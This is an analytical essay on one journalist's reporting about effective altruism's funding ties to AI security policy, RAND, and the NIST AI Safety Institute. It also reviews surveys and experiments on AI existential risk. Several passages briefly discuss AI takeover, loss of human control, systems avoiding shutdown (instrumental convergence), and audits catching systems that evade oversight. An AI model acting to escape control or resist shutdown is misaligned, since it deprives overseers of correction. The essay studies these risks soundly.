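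The RAND report she had cited had five authors, all with strong ties to the movement. One of them, RAND's chief executive Jason Matheny, also sat on the trust that chooses part of Anthropic's board. Her first article had therefore presented Anthropic and RAND as separate sources even though RAND's head helped oversee Anthropic. Open Philanthropy had helped pay for the report and for Nevo's research center. It had also given $100 million to Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), the employer of Helen Toner, who had recently left OpenAI's board.

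The other connections were looser. Clinton had spoken at an EA-funded security forum and ran an information security book club for people aligned with the movement. 80,000 Hours recommended securing AI systems as a career. Readers of the first article needed to know about Matheny's seat on the trust and the funding of the report, but the book club is irrelevant to whether Claude is a target for theft.

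Goldman had reported in July that Dustin Moskovitz, Open Philanthropy's main funder, had helped finance Anthropic at the start, but her December article left this out. This matters more than most of the seven, because the financing gave him a financial interest in one of the companies that the policies would affect.

Nevo told her the connections should not surprise anyone. Until recently, he said, effective altruists had been one of the main groups working on AI safety and security, so anyone with long experience of the subject had probably dealt with them. He found Politico's tone "conspiratorial", since advising governments is "literally what we do". He also said that neither he nor his center had been directly involved in the executive order or known about it, and that the order's rules on weights repeated promises that companies had made to the White House months before his report.

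The point about experience is a good one, because a small community that studies a problem before anyone else will fill the first jobs when governments start to care about it. But its members all learned the subject from one another, so agreement among five of them is weaker evidence than agreement among five strangers.

His denial covered only himself and his own small center, while Politico's report was about RAND as a whole. According to a letter from Senator Ted Cruz on the Senate Commerce Committee's website (2024), Politico reported that RAND's senior information scientist and other staff gave the White House "substantial" written drafts. Goldman's article gives that job title to Jeff Alstott, one of Nevo's co-authors. RAND's spokesperson said the organization had provided only initial recommendations for some provisions.

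### What the grants can prove

Links like these prove that people had the opportunity to influence one another and a reason to stay on good terms, but not that anyone changed a conclusion to please a donor. Donors often choose people who already agree with them, as the Washington Examiner's *Documents show how a tech-connected nonprofit shaped Biden-era AI policy* (2026) points out. In that case the money doesn't change what any researcher thinks, but officials hear the donor's view more often.

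The grants to RAND fit this second explanation better. Open Philanthropy's *RAND Corporation — Emerging Technology Initiatives* records a gift of $10.5 million in October 2023, to be spent at Matheny's discretion. Open Philanthropy had earlier given him $5.5 million on the same terms, saying it was impressed by his past work. The two gifts make up the $16 million that Cruz cited. Good Ventures' *RAND Corporation — Emerging Technology Initiatives (2025)* lists another $2.5 million in May 2025, again at Matheny's discretion. A funder that wanted particular findings would have set tighter terms, unless it already trusted the recipient's judgement.

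Open Philanthropy's choice of grantees matters because it provides so much of the funding. The Washington Examiner puts its gifts to CSET at $97 million between 2019 and 2021, close to Goldman's figure, and reports that this was almost all the center's funding. Matheny founded CSET before going to the White House and then RAND. Open Philanthropy has since conceded part of Goldman's argument. In *AI Safety and Security Need More Funders* (2025), written just before it renamed itself Coefficient Giving, it described itself and Good Ventures, its largest funding partner, as "a concentrated share" of AI safety philanthropy and said that other donors could correct its blind spots. It also said that a policy group's funding sources affect its positioning and influence.

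Politico had described a more direct route to influence that October, in another article Goldman said she had missed. *The truth about how the AI sausage is being made in Washington* (Lazzaro, 2023) reports that Open Philanthropy was paying the salaries of more than a dozen AI fellows in congressional offices, federal agencies and think tanks. A 1970 law allows non-profits to do this. Three senators leading the Senate's work on AI each had such a fellow, and a fourth, Richard Blumenthal, had one who came straight from OpenAI. Critics feared the fellows would steer Congress toward distant risks and away from rules that would restrict technology companies now.

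A fellow who helps draft a bill has more influence than someone who writes a think-tank report, so the concern is reasonable. Lazzaro went further and treated the fellowships as Silicon Valley lobbying from the inside. Moskovitz's stake in Anthropic gives that some support, and the Washington Examiner reports that he moved the stake to his charity in 2025 to avoid the appearance of a conflict. But Blumenthal was proposing that the government license AI, which would have put new duties on Anthropic and OpenAI as well as their rivals. The large technology companies also had their own lobbyists. By Lazzaro's count, five of them (Microsoft, Meta, Google, Apple and Amazon) together paid almost $69 million for federal lobbying in 2022.

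Cruz's letter of September 2024 shows how easily people can misuse such links. He wrongly called Open Philanthropy "the charitable arm of these AI companies" and wrote that Matheny still sat on Anthropic's trust, although his term had ended the previous December. He cited the funding to argue that the executive order was part of a plan to censor Americans, and he also attacked RAND's research on misinformation. Members of the ethics camp had spent years drawing attention to the donors behind AI safety, and Cruz was now using the same donors to discredit research on misinformation, which was one of the ethics camp's own concerns.

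### Interviews outside the movement

In January 2024 Goldman looked for people who belonged neither to effective altruism nor to effective accelerationism, the rival movement that wants AI to advance as fast as possible. This was a sensible next step, because if people without ties to effective altruism also wanted to protect model weights, the advice to do so did not depend on that movement's money.

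Nick Frosst, a co-founder of Cohere, told VentureBeat that his company guarded its model weights because losing them would hurt the business. He did not think large language models posed an existential threat, and he expected true AGI one day but not soon. Yoav Shoham, a co-founder of the Israeli company AI21 Labs, said his company kept its weights as a trade secret, but he doubted that weights were "the key enabler of bad actors". AI21 Labs preferred to prevent abuse through strict terms of use, models built for narrow tasks and close work with its customers.

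Shoham's doubt is more useful than most of the argument about funding because it concerns whether the danger is real. But his remedies don't solve the problem Clinton had described, since a thief with a copy of the file has no reason to obey the terms of use. Both men also ran companies that competed with Anthropic, so they had interests of their own.

Frosst's complaint about effective altruism was mainly moral. He said that people should question a worldview that gives "moral righteousness" to accumulating personal wealth, and that the movement was wrong to think it could calculate exactly how much good it does. This is a fair criticism of Bankman-Fried, who had justified his fortune by promising to give it away, but it is less relevant to a security officer who wants to keep criminals out of a computer.

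Marek Posard, a military sociologist at RAND, called both movements a distraction from "very real problems today". He also defended RAND, inviting "anyone to try to push an ideological agenda" there and saying it was not set up for that. His open disagreement shows that RAND tolerated critics of the movement, but not who influenced its chief executive when the White House asked for advice.

Mark Beall, a former head of AI policy at the Defense Department, ran Gladstone AI, which tests AI systems for government and companies and, he stressed, took no philanthropic money. He was irritated by the idea that outsiders had duped officials. He said many officials had worked on AI long before "self-promoted 'effective altruists' stumbled into Washington". Open Philanthropy's grants therefore cannot explain why he wanted safeguards, although he sells AI testing and so benefits when governments worry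 about AI.

Dan deBeaubien, who led AI research at the SANS Institute, a cybersecurity training company, had heard of effective altruism but seemed to think it was an AI ethics organisation. He was more concerned about what employees type into chatbots. Goldman wondered whether his profession understood the movement's influence on AI security. But a security professional can protect a file from thieves without knowing a donor's views on extinction. Protecting files is ordinary cybersecurity, which Goldman's own article lists among the present-day risks that critics accuse the movement of neglecting.

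Ian Bremmer, who runs the political risk consultancy Eurasia Group, gave the most balanced answer. He thought it wrong to assume that cynical business motives alone explained the push to secure weights. But he wanted companies to test how normal use of AI affects people's behaviour, and especially children's development, and had seen "very little of that from the EA movement". Once people treat the end of the world as a realistic possibility, he said, every other risk looks insignificant. The movement's reasoning does carry that danger, but donors can avoid it by also asking how likely a disaster is and whether money can do anything about it.

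Goldman described Bremmer as focused on present-day risks, but his main example was GPT-5, which did not yet exist. He predicted that it would come out before the American elections that November and make GPT-4 "look like a toy". OpenAI did not release GPT-5 until August 2025.

### The reported revolt at NIST

Two months later Goldman reported that Paul Christiano, a former OpenAI researcher, was about to get a senior job at the new AI Safety Institute. The Biden administration had placed the institute in the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the federal agency for measurement. Christiano had pioneered training models on people's ratings of their answers, a technique DeepMind used for Sparrow, and he had close ties to effective altruism.

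Goldman reported in VentureBeat that NIST staff and scientists were threatening to resign because they feared Christiano's views would compromise the institute's "objectivity and integrity". She attributed this to "at least two sources with direct knowledge of the situation", who wanted to remain anonymous. One source said the agency had rushed him through the hiring process without telling anyone. Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo had supposedly ordered the appointment. Goldman asked Raimondo, Christiano and the institute's director for comment, and published before any of them replied.

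Divyansh Kaushik of the Federation of American Scientists was the only person Goldman quoted by name on the appointment, and he did not take a clear side. He considered Christiano "extremely qualified" for some of the work the executive order had assigned, including work on chemical, biological and nuclear dangers. He also understood why NIST's scientists were apprehensive about measuring "hypothetical risks", and hoped Raimondo would reconsider if the appointment meant losing the best of them. Goldman also quoted a post on X in which he wrote that hiring someone quickly "should be celebrated not frowned upon".

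Effective altruists who discussed the article online objected to its sourcing. One suspected that the sources did not work at NIST, reasoning that Goldman would have said so if they did. Another replied that people leaking against their own employer might not want her to reveal where they worked. Several pointed out that she had not said how many people were threatening to leave, and that the story would be misleading if only one or two were. One of them still thought the report was more likely than not to be broadly correct.

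Granting anonymity was reasonable, because civil servants who criticize a cabinet secretary's choice can damage their careers. Goldman's failure to say how many objected is harder to excuse, because the headline described a revolt. She could have given a rough count or written that she did not have one. She also wrote that "many say" effective altruism had become "cult-like", without saying who. In an article about whether a man's associations should disqualify him, that claim was bound to count against him.

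Raimondo announced Christiano's appointment as head of AI safety on April 16, in NIST's *U.S. Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo Announces Expansion of U.S. AI Safety Institute*. It also named Rob Reich, a Stanford specialist in human-centred AI, as a senior adviser, so the leadership did not come only from the safety camp.

Slashdot's *Feds Appoint 'AI Doomer' To Run US AI Safety Institute* quotes an Ars Technica report that called Goldman's article "controversial". It also repeats estimates Christiano gave on a podcast, including a 10 to 20% chance of an AI takeover that ends with humans dying. Nobody can measure such a probability, so scientists at NIST, a measurement agency, had reason to be uneasy about it. But Christiano's job was to design tests of what advanced models can do, especially in areas that affect national security. Testers can give a model dangerous tasks and record how well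 it performs, which is much closer to the agency's usual work.

Ars Technica could not tell whether anyone had resigned and found no public announcement, according to a copy of its report on NewsBlur. No confirmed resignation over Christiano seems to have come to light since. The crisis Goldman described did not visibly happen, though the threats may have been real, since people often threaten to leave and then stay.

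The institute's later troubles had other causes. Fortune (2025) reported in February 2025 that the Trump administration was about to fire as many as 500 of NIST's roughly 3,400 employees. The administration later reorganised the institute as the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. Its director resigned in July 2026 after three months in the job, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026).

### Goldman at Fortune

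Goldman moved to Fortune in 2024, where she reported on AI and co-wrote the newsletter Eye on AI. That November, in *Elon Musk’s xAI safety whisperer just became an advisor to Scale AI*, Goldman (2024) reported that Hendrycks was now also advising Scale AI, a company that labels training data. He told her that he held no equity in the company and that it paid him $12 a year, compared with $1 from xAI. She also reported that critics had accused him of a conflict of interest over a California safety bill he helped draft, because the bill would have required audits of AI models and he had invested in a company that made tools for them. He had promised to sell his stake. This conflict was more specific than most of those in her VentureBeat articles, and she explained it without mentioning effective altruism. By June 2025, Fortune (2025) described how Washington welcomed AI companies "with open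 arms" and how Anthropic was offering models made for national security customers. Goldman left Fortune in 2026.

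## Whom she quoted, and how her sources' main claims have fared

Sceptics far outnumber believers in Goldman's reports on the dispute. The table shows whom she quoted or cited by name in nine articles from March 2023 to March 2024, and where she got their words.

| Article | Critics of the warnings | Defenders, or people with ties to the safety camp | Hard to place |
|---|---|---|---|
| Senator Murphy's tweets, March 2023 | Venkatasubramanian (interview); Melanie Mitchell (tweet) | None | None |
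| Pause letter, March 2023 | Venkatasubramanian (interview of the day before); Narayanan, Bryson, Bender (tweets); Engler (Tech Policy Press) | Marcus (New York Times, tweets) | None |
| Extinction statement, May 2023 | Hooker, Riedl, Jernite, Dietterich (interviews); Gebru, Ng (tweets); Whittaker (Fast Company) | None | None |
| Kyunghyun Cho, June 2023 | Cho (interview) | None | None |
| Hendrycks and xAI, July 2023 | Hooker, Riedl, Cho (earlier interviews); Gebru (Wired) | Hendrycks (Boston Globe); Musk (Twitter talk) | None |
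| Four AI pioneers, autumn 2023 | Ng, LeCun (posts, articles) | Hinton, Bengio (posts, articles) | None |
| Effective altruism in AI security, December 2023 | One unnamed policy expert | Clinton, Nevo (interviews) | None |
| Follow-up, January 2024 | Frosst, Posard (interviews); Aidan Gomez of Cohere (a reported letter) | Clinton, Nevo (earlier interviews) | Shoham, deBeaubien, Beall, Bremmer (interviews) |
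| NIST, March 2024 | Two unnamed sources | None | Kaushik (interview) |

That makes 18 named critics and seven people on the other side. She interviewed and quoted eight of the critics and two of the others, Clinton and Nevo. She also spoke to Dan Lahav, one of Nevo's co-authors, but didn't quote him in any of the nine articles. She interviewed Clinton and Nevo about the theft of model weights, and went back to Nevo to ask about the connections to effective altruism. None of her interviewees argues in these articles that AI might escape human control, the belief in dispute.

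The best-known ethics researchers had little direct say either. Bender and Gebru appear only through tweets and Gebru's essay in Wired. Most of the critics Goldman interviewed were machine-learning researchers, and three of them, Hooker and Frosst at Cohere and Jernite at Hugging Face, worked for companies with a commercial interest in language models. People who sell models and people who want to restrain the sellers can both dislike talk of extinction, but for different reasons.

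VentureBeat's *AI pioneers Hinton, Ng, LeCun, Bengio amp up x-risk debate* is the most balanced of the nine, with two researchers on each side. Hinton and Bengio had just joined 22 other experts in asking companies and governments to spend a third of their AI research budgets on safety. Ng accused big technology companies of "lying" about some risks to shut out competitors. LeCun did not go that far, but he thought some technology leaders were "genuinely worried" but wrong, and had a "superiority complex". Nobody in the article speaks for the ethics camp. Ng most feared regulations that would "suppress open-source and crush innovation", while Bender and Gebru were asking for more regulation.

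In her May 2023 report on the extinction statement, Goldman wrote that many people thought the focus on x-risk came "to the detriment of a necessary focus on current, measurable AI risks", such as bias, misinformation, high-risk applications and cybersecurity. She used nearly the same words in three other VentureBeat articles: *The widening web of effective altruism in AI security*, *AI and policy leaders debate web of effective altruism in AI security* and *NIST staffers revolt against potential appointment of effective altruist AI researcher*.

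Goldman reused this background sentence, which is normal practice for reporters, but she changed its wording. She replaced "many" with "critics of the EA focus", which turned a complaint about an idea into a complaint about a movement. She also changed "cybersecurity" to "traditional cybersecurity", probably because the December article was about protecting a file from theft. She kept the word "necessary", which favours the critics. None of the four articles offers evidence, beyond her sources' impressions, that work on present harms had suffered.

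Her best defence is that she was covering a backlash and so had to quote the people behind it. The backlash extended well beyond her contacts. *Big bang, low bar*, an article on how people weigh risks in public, cites a 2023 editorial in Nature that told readers to stop talking about "tomorrow's AI doomsday", and a dismissive Washington Post piece published a week later. The previous day's headlines had also gone entirely to the signers of the extinction statement. This defence justifies the choice of speakers in the May report fairly well, but not the report's statement that most AI researchers were not highly concerned about x-risk, which is a claim of fact.

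### Was x-risk a fringe concern?

Hooker had called x-risk a "fringe topic" at a conference. Cho went further in his interview, calling the people worried about it "a fringe group" even within machine learning. In *Existential risk I don't get it*, Ng cited the Stanford computer scientist Chris Manning's similar view that a "large, quiet majority" of people in AI are focused on other things.

The best test is *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024), a survey by the research group AI Impacts of 2,778 people who had published at leading AI venues. In autumn 2023, AI Impacts asked each of them one of three versions of the extinction question. The first version was about the probability that "future AI advances" would cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". The second was about the same outcome resulting from humans' inability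 to control advanced AI. The third was the same as the first, but with a limit of 100 years.

The first version received 1,321 answers, with a median of 5% and a mean of 16.2%. The mean is higher because a minority gave very high numbers. The second version, about losing control, had a median of 10%, even though losing control is only one of the ways AI advances could end in disaster and so can't be likelier than all of them together. Different people answered each version, so nobody contradicted themselves, but the result suggests the answers are rough guesses that shift with the wording. The question also counts permanent disempowerment, so 5% is not an estimate of extinction alone.

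Only about 15% of the people contacted took part, and researchers who worry about AI may have been more likely to reply. But even if everyone who didn't reply would have answered zero, about 7% of those contacted would still put the risk at 5% or more, and that is the lowest plausible figure. AI Impacts had found the same 5% median in the summer of 2022, before ChatGPT, so the publicity of 2023 can't explain the result. Goldman could have cited that earlier survey in May 2023.

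Hooker may well have been right about what researchers discussed at her conference, but Cho's version is much harder to defend. A researcher can work full-time on translation software and still think there's a one-in-twenty chance that AI ends in catastrophe. The survey doesn't show how much such people worry, though, because typing a number into a form takes no effort. Most respondents also thought good outcomes from superhuman AI were more likely than bad ones.

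*Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025), a smaller survey, notes that estimates of the chance of an AI catastrophe range from 99% (the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy) to effectively zero (LeCun). Of the 111 experts surveyed, 78% agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks. Only 21% had heard of "instrumental convergence", the argument that almost any goal gives a system reason to avoid being switched off, and the least worried experts tended to be the least familiar with such ideas.

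Safety researchers' critics may be sceptical partly because they haven't read the research. But their unfamiliarity with it could as easily be a result of their scepticism, since people who find an argument silly don't usually go on to learn its vocabulary.

The answers also depend greatly on who is asked. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) put an adapted version of the first AI Impacts question to the audience of an event at Harvard. Before the event, their mean answer was 50.5%, about three times the researchers' mean. People who attend an event about AI and extinction are not typical of other people. The Harvard survey also used slightly different wording, offered ranges instead of a blank space, and came more than two years later, after AI had become much more capable.

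### Does talk of extinction crowd out present harms?

Goldman's sources made this charge more often than any other. Hoes and Gilardi (2025), two political scientists at the University of Zurich, tested it in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*. They ran three online experiments with 10,800 participants in all, and registered in advance what they would measure. Some participants read news headlines that presented AI as a catastrophic risk, while others read headlines about its immediate effects on society or about its benefits. Everyone then said how worried they were about various dangers.

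Reading headlines about AI catastrophe made people more worried about catastrophe but did not change their concern about present harms such as bias and misinformation. If talk of doom distracted people from those harms, that concern should have fallen. Every group worried more about the present harms than about catastrophe.

Hoes did not set out to help the safety camp. The blog post *Worries about AI are usually complements not substitutes* welcomes the finding and reproduces her tweet announcing it, but criticizes her for calling existential risk "sci-fi doom". Her co-author Gilardi told the University of Zurich that public discussion "shouldn't be 'either-or'".

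The finding is strong evidence about what readers think, but much weaker evidence about what Goldman's sources were complaining of. Riedl had already granted that worry is unlimited, and had complained about money and attention instead. Gebru's comparison with a flood of web traffic was about months of coverage, which a few headlines can't reproduce. Hoes and Gilardi did not measure grants, newspaper space or legislators' time. To test the charge properly, researchers would have to track all three and estimate where they would have gone without the warnings.

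Campaigners have since found that warnings of extinction don't hold the public's attention well. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025), who work for advocacy and communications groups, tested messages about AI and found that concern rises when the message is about jobs, relationships or mental health. A safety campaigner who acts on this finding will end up talking about the ethics camp's subjects. They think warnings of extinction fail because people avoid thinking about death, underestimate how fast compounding processes grow, and cannot picture themselves in the story. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues want the public to press for AI regulation, so they have a stake in the result, but the Zurich experiments found similar priorities among the public.

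Independent audits of AI laboratories could serve both camps, as could the liability law that the Center for AI Safety backed in 2023. In TIME that year, Jan Brauner and Alan Chan pointed out that audits had already exposed bias in facial recognition and might later catch a system evading human control.

### How separate are the camps?

*Don't slip into binary thinking about AI* (2023) argues that the two camps are largely a caricature. It says the name "ethics" is misleading because some of the most prominent moral philosophers working on AI are longtermists, and that "safety" wrongly implies that a person harmed by a biased system was never unsafe. It finds that both groups distrust the technology companies, want more accountability, and blame competition between companies for much of the trouble.

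The essay does identify one real difference, in how likely each group thinks AI is to get out of control. Safety researchers expect that uncontrollable systems will eventually be possible if the technology keeps developing, while ethics researchers think the chance is negligible for the foreseeable future. Much of the rest of the dispute follows from this, because someone who thinks the danger is close to zero will see money spent on it as wasted, and may start to question the motives of the people asking for it.

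Different manners make the dispute worse. The essay recounts anecdotes of safety researchers who went to ethics conferences and asked people directly why they dismissed the risk. Such blunt questions are normal among effective altruists, but the ethics researchers felt interrogated.

The essay draws on published quarrels and private conversations, so it can't show how many people fit the stereotypes. By late 2023 the subject was touchy enough that the essay withholds some references and its reviewers' names.

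Several people in Goldman's articles, including Marcus and Dietterich, don't fit neatly into either the ethics or the safety camp. Organisations can be just as hard to classify. AlgorithmWatch works on present harms, but in *Engaging with Long-term AI Risk Narratives* (2025) it takes long-term risks seriously, finds gaps in both longtermism and effective altruism, and refuses to make AGI its only focus.

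Senator Murphy may be the clearest case of someone being put in the wrong camp. Venkatasubramanian told Goldman that the senator had fallen into a trap laid by talk of "alien intelligence". Melanie Mitchell, who had led the criticism of Murphy's tweets, records his answer in *Thoughts on a Crazy Week in AI News*. Murphy said he knew that AI doesn't learn as a person does and had been using shorthand, and added, "I'm not talking about AI going rogue and destroying humanity." He accused the researchers of bullying politicians out of regulating technology by mocking their vocabulary, which Mitchell wrote made her "feel terrible". Murphy and Venkatasubramanian both wanted regulation, and their argument that week was over Murphy's wording.
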